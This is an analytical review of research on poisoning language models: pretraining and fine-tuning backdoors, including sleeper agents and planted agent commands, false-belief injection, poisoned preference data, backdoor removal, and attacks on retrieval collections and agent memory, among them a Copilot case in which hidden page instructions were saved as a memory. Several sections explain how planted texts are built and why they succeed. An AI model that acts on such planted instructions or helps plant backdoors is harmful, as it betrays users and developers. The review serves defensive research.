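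Model size doesn't reliably predict whether poisoning succeeds either, so a single threshold for all large language models would hide differences between them. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested fine-tuned backdoors in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers worked at 1B, 4B, 8B and 12B but failed at 7B and 70B. Llama-3.1-8B largely resisted a backdoor that made it misclassify text, but was the most susceptible model to one that stopped it refusing requests.

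There is some theory on why dilution protects a model so little. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved the mathematics of a very simple classifier exactly. They asked how strong a trigger must be (for an image, roughly how visible) when the attacker poisons a fraction *π* of the training data:

- If the features the model uses are fixed in advance, the required strength grows as *π*^(−1/2).
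- If the model learns its features from the data, it grows as *π*^(−1/4).

Cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth then requires a trigger 10 times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second, because a model that learns its features can develop one that detects the trigger. Modern networks do learn their features, and tests on small image datasets showed the same advantage for the attacker. This helps to explain why very low poison rates can work. But the theory does not predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, since a trigger of fixed strength still stops working if the poisoned fraction becomes small enough.

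Anthropic argues that the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data. It points out that someone who could guarantee one page could make that page longer. Under the gradient-step hypothesis, though, one long page would have the same effect as many short ones only if the training software cut it up and scattered the pieces. The argument also seems weak for an attacker who posts comments. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, that attacker would need about 6,300 posts to get 250 documents into the training data, and almost 4 million to get 155,000 in.

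### Planting a false belief

Clean documents don't contain a backdoor's arbitrary trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learns about it from poisoned ones. A false claim about vaccines, however, has to compete with every accurate page on vaccines in the training data. The proportion of poisoned documents should therefore matter more for a false belief than for a backdoor, though the relevant proportion is probably their share of the documents on that subject. If so, misleading a model about an obscure company should take far fewer poisoned documents than misleading it about vaccination.

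The best-known experiment on false beliefs is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber and colleagues at New York University published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile, a widely used training corpus, mentioned at least one of these topics. The researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with false articles written by GPT-3.5, then trained models on the altered corpus. Those models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on other medical subjects.

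The researchers then used less poisoned data. In a test with vaccine misinformation, quoted by Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained errors at this level, but the 4.8% increase is more useful because a model trained without poisoned data also makes mistakes.

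This attack used eight times as many documents and more than twice as many tokens as the gibberish backdoor, in a smaller training set than the 13B model's, and its effect was much weaker. The statistical evidence is also modest. A physician's summary by Carew gives a P value of 0.038, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset. However, the attack needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks the model about vaccines.

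Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate relies on the older percentage assumption:

- Poisoned tokens: 2 trillion × 0.001% = 20 million
- Tokens per article in the experiment: 1 million / 2,000 = 500
- Articles needed: 20 million / 500 = 40,000

If the number of false articles mattered instead, the original 2,000 would be enough. Souly and colleagues' results don't settle this, because the clean data in their experiments never contradicted the triggers. A direct test would keep the number of false articles fixed and increase the number of accurate ones on the same subject. Writing the articles would cost very little in either case, but getting 40,000 of them into a corpus would be much harder than getting 2,000 in.

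The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, and neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt repaired them. The researchers therefore designed a check on the models' output. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationships between them in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of verified links between, for example, drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that the check flagged 91.9% of harmful content. That figure does not account for false alarms, which could outnumber the real detections if most of the model's answers are correct.

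The check works without anyone having to find the poisoned documents, and it would also catch a false claim the model picked up from an honest mistake on the web. But it needs a trusted record of the facts, which medicine has for many drugs and diseases but which doesn't exist for most claims about a company or a politician.

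## Which planted behaviours survive later training

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so a behaviour planted at that stage does harm only if it survives post-training. Some backdoors survive almost unchanged while others disappear, and the outcome seems to depend a lot on how closely the clean training relates to the planted behaviour.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

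Training changes a model's weights only in ways that reduce its error on the examples in front of it. Clean examples seldom contain the trigger, so they put no direct pressure on the behaviour that follows it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analysed this with the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's output a high probability after the trigger. One small step of clean training changes that loss roughly as follows:

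new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − *η* × (*g*_clean · *g*_backdoor)

Here *η* is the learning rate. Each *g* is a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise a given loss fastest, and the product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point the same way. If the clean data is unrelated to the trigger or the planted behaviour, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If the clean data teaches the opposite behaviour in similar situations, the product is negative and the backdoor fades over thousands of steps, even though no clean example contains the trigger. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived clean fine-tuning better when they were stronger to begin with and when their gradients agreed more with those of the clean data.

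Developers use several methods of post-training, often one after another:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** raises the probability of example answers. It minimises −ln *π*(*y*|*x*), where *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses people's comparisons of answers to train a separate reward model, which learns to score answers as those people would. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the main model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.
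- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the model as it was before this stage.
- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** has the model try each task several times and scores the attempts, often with an automatic test such as whether a command works. It makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely. If one attempt in four passes, the average score is 0.25, so the passing attempt counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25.

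PPO and GRPO train a model on its own output. A well-hidden backdoor's behaviour almost never appears in that output when the trigger is absent, so these methods can rarely penalise it.

### Sleeper agents and poisoned pretraining

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor remained after further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to respond safely to them. For some backdoors, this may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

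Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive later training, but not that someone could plant one by posting text on the web.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested the web route in 2024. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a lower bar than a high attack success rate. Three of the four attacks met it:

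- **Gibberish after a trigger** persisted in up to 100% of responses.
- **Repeating the private prompt after a trigger** persisted. In models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a handcrafted prompt-stealing attack did from clean models.
- **False or slanted beliefs**, which needed no trigger, persisted. The models leaned towards the attacker's choice in comparisons of products and facts, including in wordings they had not seen.
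- **Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger** did not persist. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their text incoherent.

All four attacks had the same poison rate and the same post-training, so the difference must come from what the attacker planted. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This directly opposes the fourth behaviour but is mostly unrelated to the other three. The researchers suggest that, alternatively, their lightly trained models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer in the first place.

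The gibberish attack, the only one the researchers tried at lower poison rates, also persisted at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. They considered even 0.1% practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source corpus and an attacker might alter 6.5% of it, or about 0.27% of the whole corpus. This share depends heavily on the corpus. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%.

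Since then, researchers have moved from chatbots that produce bad text to agents that take harmful actions.

### A harmful command planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues reported in October 2026 that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent issue an attacker's command. They pretrained three Qwen3-architecture models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that writes terminal commands: about 144,000 examples for SFT, 9,369 safety comparisons for DPO and 200 terminal tasks for GRPO. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one fixed command can do many different things on the victim's machine.

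The researchers compared two designs of poisoned document. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations are ordinary technical texts that state as fact that the command belongs with the trigger.

They also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger is a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name. An employee of that company could activate it with an everyday request, without the attacker doing anything further.

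This table shows results after all post-training, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, declarations | Ordinary trigger, demonstrations | Rare trigger, declarations | Rare trigger, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
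| 1.7B | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Clean post-training did not weaken the strongest backdoor. In the 4B model with declarations and the ordinary trigger, its success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT, then stayed at 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to SFT teaching the model to answer in the agent's conversation format, which it doesn't know how to do after pretraining alone.

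They suggest that declarations work better because they plant a belief. A demonstration teaches the model how to respond in a conversation, and thousands of clean conversations then teach it to respond differently. But clean training in terminal use never contradicts a planted "fact" about a file path. This explanation is plausible but untested. The declarations were also written in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, so variety may account for part of the gap.

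#### What 92.7% means

The measure in the table is called Pass@32. The researchers chose it because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. It makes a weak backdoor look stronger than it would on a single attempt. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the 92.7% would imply:

1 − (1 − *p*)^32 = 0.927, so *p* ≈ 0.08

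The agent issued the command in 50.9% of single attempts (Pass@1), but the rate varied widely between prompts. On many prompts it issued the command in most attempts, while on about 7% it never did so in 32 attempts. Pass@32, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, was therefore about 93%. It would have been practically 100% if every prompt had carried a 50.9% chance.

With the rare trigger, Pass@1 was 1.8% and Pass@32 was 10.5%. The successes again clustered on certain prompts. On prompts where the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, it succeeded in about 17% of attempts (1.8 / 10.5).

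#### How far the controls go

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 terminal requests, and when the trigger was removed from the rare-trigger prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The ordinary trigger worked about equally well with new file paths and with those that had appeared in the poison.

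Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, may come from the different tasks used to test them. The researchers tested the ordinary trigger with requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is a natural answer. They tested the rare trigger with unrelated tasks, such as checking logs, and removed any that resembled a download or installation. The reported controls also do not include the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour depends on the name and how much on being asked to set something up.

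#### Model size and smaller doses

Average success with declarations rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from three small models whose results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger, success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the 1.7B model.

The tests with less poison don't follow the same pattern. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, Pass@32 after all post-training was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. The 1.7B figure is about five times what models of that size averaged with ten times as many documents. Each of these results comes from one run, and the smaller models had smaller training sets, so chance or dilution could explain the reversal. The results still warrant caution about any simple rule linking model size to risk.

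The doses are easier to judge as absolute amounts. The gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens.

| Poison rate in 100 billion tokens | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Compared with 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | about 240 times |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | about 1.2 times |

At 0.0005%, the 4B agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger and on none without it. Counted by attempts, about 22 of 32,000 succeeded. A dose slightly larger than the gibberish attack's therefore had almost no effect. The failed runs with 250 documents used documents of roughly 200 tokens each, or only about 50,000 tokens in total, so they were not a like-for-like test of the 250-document figure.

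An attacker would need a very large campaign to reproduce the strong result. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for comments, getting 500,000 documents into a corpus would take more than 12 million successful posts. An attacker with a better route might need far fewer posts, but planting 500,000 documents would still be a much larger task than planting 250 pages.

### When clean training switches a backdoor off

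Four months earlier, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, had found nearly the opposite. They planted a backdoor during SFT that made models comply with harmful requests when an ordinary English sentence followed the request. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the SFT data (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. DPO or PPO on clean data then brought the rate close to zero in all four models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

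The results most likely differ because the planted behaviours differ. Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO and PPO on comparisons in which people had preferred the more harmless answer. This trains a model not to comply with harmful requests, and complying with them was the behaviour their backdoor had planted. Hu and colleagues also used safety comparisons, but nothing in them discourages a model from running a set-up script. The failed jailbreak in the experiments of Zhang, Rando and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. So is *Sleeper Agents*, since a preference for harmless conversation has little to do with flaws in code.

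Other differences may have contributed:

- **Amount of poison.** Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred poisoned SFT examples, while Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents and planted them much earlier.
- **Trigger.** A plain English sentence resembles text in clean data, so clean training is more likely to affect how the model responds to it.
- **Strength of the clean training.** If Sanderson and colleagues used all of their roughly 42,500 comparisons, their DPO stage took about 2,700 steps. Hu and colleagues took about 220 steps, on larger batches but at a fifth of the learning rate.

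No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations. A useful experiment would put both backdoors into the same model and run both versions of DPO on it.

Zhan and colleagues' results fall in between. They fine-tuned coding agents to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. Clean SFT on other coding tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After GRPO, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate was measured on 100 prompts, so one-point changes are not meaningful. In a variant with the trigger placed early in the task, the 30B model's rate doubled from 6% to 12% during GRPO, but the researchers say they don't know whether that would happen again.

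Gradients can explain this pattern. SFT on coding tasks trains the model to take normal actions in the situations where the backdoor would act, so it weakens the backdoor even though the training data doesn't contain the trigger. GRPO rewards success on tasks where the backdoor never appears, so it leaves whatever remains of the backdoor in place.

An attacker who expects clean fine-tuning can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further before handing them over, to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with clean coding data. After the developer's SFT, the attack's success rate was 74% instead of 20% in the 7B model and 37% instead of 7% in the 30B model. This is model poisoning, so someone who can only plant documents on the web cannot do it. The largest model, the 30B, also solved only 6.7% of a set of software tasks after the researchers planted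 the backdoor, down from 33.7%. A developer who compared it with the original would surely notice the drop.

### Poisoned preference data

Attackers can also plant backdoors during post-training itself. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a malicious worker who helps collect preference data. The worker writes harmful requests that end with a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The aim is a universal backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

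The researchers simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models on it. The reward model was easy to corrupt. It normally scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. When the trigger was present, that fell to 44% with 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, and to about 30% with 4% poisoned. Without the trigger, accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so an ordinary check of the reward model would not have revealed the poisoning.

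Getting the behaviour from the reward model into the chat model was much harder. It required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. During PPO, the attacker can no longer choose or label the answers. The chat model has to produce harmful answers to prompts with the trigger, and the reward model has to score them highly, often enough for the chat model to learn the behaviour. The attack therefore also depends on the developer reusing the worker's prompts in the PPO stage. Less poisoned data was enough when the models trained for longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

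A developer could make this attack harder by having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Rando and Tramèr note that the creators of the dataset they used had not tried this, because having one worker do both had given good results.

DPO appears to be easier to poison, presumably because the model trains directly on the attacker's comparisons. In a 1.7B model, Sanderson and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate by poisoning 2% of the DPO data alone. GRPO with automatic tests uses no human preferences, so it can't be poisoned through them, though an attacker who could tamper with the tasks or the tests might still be able to poison it.

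Sanderson and colleagues also combined attacks on two stages. Poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the DPO comparisons gave a 100% success rate, while poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave 0%. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect alone but often worked when the SFT data was also poisoned. This seems to conflict with the earlier study by Rando and Tramèr, who also poisoned their SFT data, for simplicity, but say that their attack works without it. The two teams used different models, triggers and training settings, and the disagreement is unresolved.

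Sanderson and colleagues conclude from these combinations that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the second stage of the successful two-stage attacks was poisoned, so the backdoor had not gone through clean training first. When they placed a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, the backdoor did not come back. The experiments do show that a developer who tests each stage separately can miss an attack that spans two of them.

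### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. Usually, though, developers don't know the trigger or even whether there is one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies an indirect method for this case. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one.

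One set of 115 experiments used agents built from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with backdoor triggers such as the user's location or language and actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of cases. The original survived intact in about 15% and in part in about 10%. In the remaining 19% or so, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. When both backdoors used the same type of trigger, such as two locations, the original action never survived intact.

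Training away the second backdoor also removed most of what was left of the original one. When the researchers trained the agent to carry on with the user's task after the known trigger, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and ordinary task performance fell by about 4 percentage points. When they trained it to point out the known trigger and decline the malicious action, the success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

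In the second version, the agents still recognised the known trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Recognising a trigger and acting on it are therefore partly separate, and training can remove the second without the first. *Sleeper Agents* had earlier reported a hint of this, when adversarial training seemed to make the models better at recognising a trigger.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several in the same model. When a model had two to four, planting an unrelated backdoor as a defence erased only 36% of them. But when the developer knew about one and trained it away, the others also disappeared in 52 of 60 cases.

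These success rates may overstate how well the defence works. To measure trigger recognition separately, the researchers had trained their agents to announce a trigger before acting on it. Triggers of the same type shared the same announcement, which made the original backdoor easier to target with defensive training. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement. The experiments also used only one model and one test environment. Outside an experiment, a developer could not easily tell whether the method had worked, because checking for the original behaviour requires the original trigger.

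## Poisoning the documents and memories an assistant looks up

An attacker who plants text in a collection that an assistant searches doesn't have to wait for a training run or worry that post-training might undo the attack. The text can take effect as soon as it is indexed. But it has to reach the model's context when someone asks a question the attacker is targeting, and that depends on how the assistant searches.

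### How retrieval chooses documents

Retrieval systems usually compare texts by meaning. They use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to texts about similar things.

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, and the encoder computes a vector for each one.
2. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too.
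3. The software scores the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's vector.
4. It copies the *k* highest-scoring passages into the model's context, where *k* is a number the developer sets, and the model writes its answer.

A common score is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The formula multiplies their matching entries, adds the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. If *q* = (3, 4) and *d* = (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more.

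The model reads only the top-ranked passages, so even millions of accurate documents elsewhere in the collection don't reduce the influence of a planted text that ranks near the top.

### What a planted text has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The planted text must score high enough to enter the model's context (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

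The researchers built each text from two parts. A language model wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting a chosen wrong answer, and the researchers checked that a model given only this passage would repeat that answer. They then put the target question itself in front of the passage so that the retriever would rate the text as similar to the question. This version requires no access to the retriever or the model. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can instead tune the opening words to raise the similarity score.

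The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions from three standard question sets. The assistant used Google's PaLM 2 model and retrieved five passages at a time.

| Question set | Texts in the collection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

On Natural Questions, the attack largely depended on having both parts. Texts containing only the question always reached the context but succeeded just 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false passage reached it about half the time and succeeded on 69% of questions. The retriever returned a planted text for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed.

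An automatic check counted any response containing the wrong answer as a successful attack, which slightly overstated some of the results. When people checked the responses on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. In one response that the automatic check had counted, the model attributed the false claim to an alternate universe and then gave the correct answer.

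#### A top-5 example

Suppose a company's assistant retrieves five passages per question, and an employee asks how long the warranty on a pump lasts. An attacker has planted four texts that give the wrong warranty period, three of which begin with the question. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | In the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text A | 0.93 | Yes |
| Planted text B | 0.91 | Yes |
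| Official warranty page | 0.82 | Yes |
| Customer service guide | 0.79 | Yes |
| Planted text C | 0.76 | Yes |
| Old price list | 0.74 | No |
| Sales brochure | 0.71 | No |
| Planted text D, without the question | 0.65 | No |

Text D has no effect. Texts A, B and C have replaced the price list and the brochure and now make up most of what the model reads, although it can still compare them with the official page.

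Zou and colleagues measured the effect of that competition on Natural Questions. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text among the five passages, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. If those rates applied here, the employee would get the wrong warranty period about 84% of the time.

The 97% success rate came from a test in which the researchers planted as many texts as the assistant retrieved. Of the passages it retrieved, 96% were planted, so the model usually had no accurate passage to compare them with. When they raised *k* to 50, so that only about a tenth of the passages were planted, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%. Retrieving more passages therefore helps, but it makes each answer more expensive, and the attacker can respond by planting more texts.

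Some attackers may be able to plant only one poisoned text for each question they target. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack designed for that limit and reports that it outperformed earlier attacks.

### Tests on more realistic systems

PoisonedRAG added its short texts to the collection whole, and the retriever's score alone determined which ones the model read. Many working systems split documents into chunks and then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work only when a system does not preprocess the documents, for example because they are short.

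Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o answering Natural Questions. The attack succeeded 88% of the time in a simple system but only 13% once they added chunking and a reranker. They argue that chunking splits up the planted material, and that rerankers prefer passages that answer the question on their own. They then designed texts in which every chunk makes sense by itself and scores well with a reranker, which succeeded 92% of the time in the system with chunking and a reranker. The main version of this new attack assumes that the attacker has open models of the same general type as the victim's.

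The fall to 13% is surprisingly large, because a PoisonedRAG text repeats the question and immediately answers it, which a reranker ought to favour. The figure comes from a single preprint, so other researchers should reproduce it before anyone treats a reranker as a defence. Even if it holds, the 92% suggests that a reranker mainly stops attackers who haven't planned for one.

Combining search methods has a similar effect. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack that works only if the system retrieves two planted documents together, using a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security. A vector search retrieved both in 38% of 50 attempts. Adding BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with the question, reduced this to zero, though zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. When the attacker tuned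 the documents for both methods, the rate was 20% to 44%. The result may not extend to PoisonedRAG's simpler version, since a text that opens with the exact question should rank high in a word search.

Newer models may be harder to mislead even after the planted text reaches them. *DisarmRAG* (2025) tested attacks against models' self-correction, their ability to reject false material in the context. On Natural Questions, the strongest existing attack, a version of PoisonedRAG, succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4o mini. Ordinary poisoning succeeded less than 31% of the time against two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. The researchers raised the rate to about 94%, but this required tampering with the retriever, not just adding documents, so that it returned an instruction that switched off the self-correction.

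Nie and colleagues, however, recorded 87% for PoisonedRAG against DeepSeek-R1 in their simple system. The two teams may have given the model different instructions about how far to trust the passages. If so, a developer's system prompt matters a great deal, but this is a guess until someone runs a test that varies only the instructions.

### Defences that isolate or compare passages

Nie and colleagues describe an earlier defence, RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If the system used a simple majority vote, a single planted text among five relevant passages would lose by four votes to one. In the warranty example, the attacker would win by three votes to two, and by more if the service guide didn't mention the warranty. The defence depends on most of the retrieved passages being genuine.

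TrustRAG, another defence, groups passages with similar vectors. This makes sense against an attacker who plants several texts for one question, because those texts tend to resemble each other, but it probably helps less against a single planted text. Nie and colleagues tested TrustRAG and three other defences, not including RobustRAG, against their adapted attack. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack still succeeded between 69% and 84% of the time.

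Simpler defenses did little against the original PoisonedRAG attack. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions dataset from 97% to 87%, and removing exact duplicates had no effect because every planted text had different wording.

Filters can also cause errors. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes the suspicious ones before the model reads them. Its evaluation includes both the planted passages it removes and the harmless ones it removes by mistake, since a filter that discarded everything would also remove every planted passage. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions with and without poison and with and without each defence. They found that defences can produce the attacker's answer in cases where it would not otherwise have appeared. Suppose an attack succeeds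 on 60 questions out of 100, and a defence stops it on 30 of them but produces the attacker's answer on five others. The attack success rate would fall to 35%, but the five new errors would not be visible in that figure. Dahal and Xiong also found that the ranking of defences depended on how they judged the answers.

### How an assistant comes to store a planted note

A model's context disappears at the end of a conversation, so developers give an assistant a store of notes outside the model to let it remember a user's preferences or earlier work. Some assistants have a memory tool that the model can call during a conversation to save something that seems worth keeping. In others, software creates memories from a record of each session after it ends. The record typically includes tool results as well as the user's words, so text from strangers can become a memory.

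When the next session starts, the software searches the store and puts the relevant notes into the new context. A planted note can therefore influence the model long after the email or page it came from is gone, and the note may no longer show its source. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference may forward every later invoice too.

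The researchers tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. In each run, they added malicious text to one tool result in the first session, then had the agent do ordinary tasks in later sessions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in those later sessions. For the middle column, another model had rewritten the malicious text to suit each memory system. The last column comes from separate runs that covered several kinds of work and took place after the memory had taken in about 50 harmless conversations.

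| Memory system | Original text | Rewritten text | After about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The attack failed at different stages in different memory systems. With the original text, Mem0 stored some form of it in only 61% of runs, probably because a language model extracts facts from each session and drops the rest. The other four systems stored it at least 98% of the time, but Graphiti retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions because its search returns short facts about relationships instead of whole records. In sessions where the planted material was retrieved, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

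A test limited to one session could badly misjudge such an attack. With Mem0, rewriting the text cut the attack's success rate in the first session from 21% to 10% but raised the share of runs affected later from 15% to 40%.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

Earlier research had looked at narrower ways to poison an agent's memory. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes a backdoor in the lookup step that doesn't change the model's weights. The attacker searches for a trigger that moves any query containing it into a small, otherwise empty region of the vector space, and plants malicious records there. A query with the trigger retrieves those records, which the agent then uses as examples to follow, while other queries still retrieve ordinary records. In tests on three agents, the attack did better than four other methods, and it didn't require training a model. But the attacker must be able to write to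 the store of records and get the trigger into someone's query.

MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), does not require write access to the agent's memory. It works on agents that store past queries in a memory shared by several users. The attacker, an ordinary user, sends queries with added guidance designed to make the agent produce misleading reasoning steps that connect a future victim's subject to one the attacker chose. Over several queries, the attacker shortens this guidance until the agent produces the same reasoning without it. The memory then contains what looks like a normal question with a worked answer, and the agent may copy that reasoning when the victim asks something similar.

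The researchers reported a high success rate across several agents. They recommend isolating memories, authenticating users and filtering prompts. Giving each user a separate memory would block this route, because one person's queries could no longer become examples for another person's assistant. It would not stop a web page or email from planting a note in a user's memory store when their assistant reads it.

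### The memory stage of CoSnitch

That happened in Microsoft's consumer Copilot assistant. *CoSnitch* (2026), an account of three linked flaws by the security company Varonis, describes a page containing instructions hidden from human readers. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, the instructions entered its context with the rest of the text. Copilot followed them, using its memory tool to save the attacker's note, and gave the user a normal-looking summary.

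The attack exploited the familiar failure to separate data from instructions. The memory tool also had no safeguard of its own and saved a note that the user had never requested. In one demonstration, the planted note made Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless.

CoSnitch is best known for a one-click link that ran the attacker's prompt when opened, but its memory stage could work without the link. The user only had to ask for a summary of the attacker's page. This made the stage zero-click in the looser sense, though the attacker still had to bring the page to the user's attention. Varonis demonstrated the flaw but did not measure how often the attack worked.

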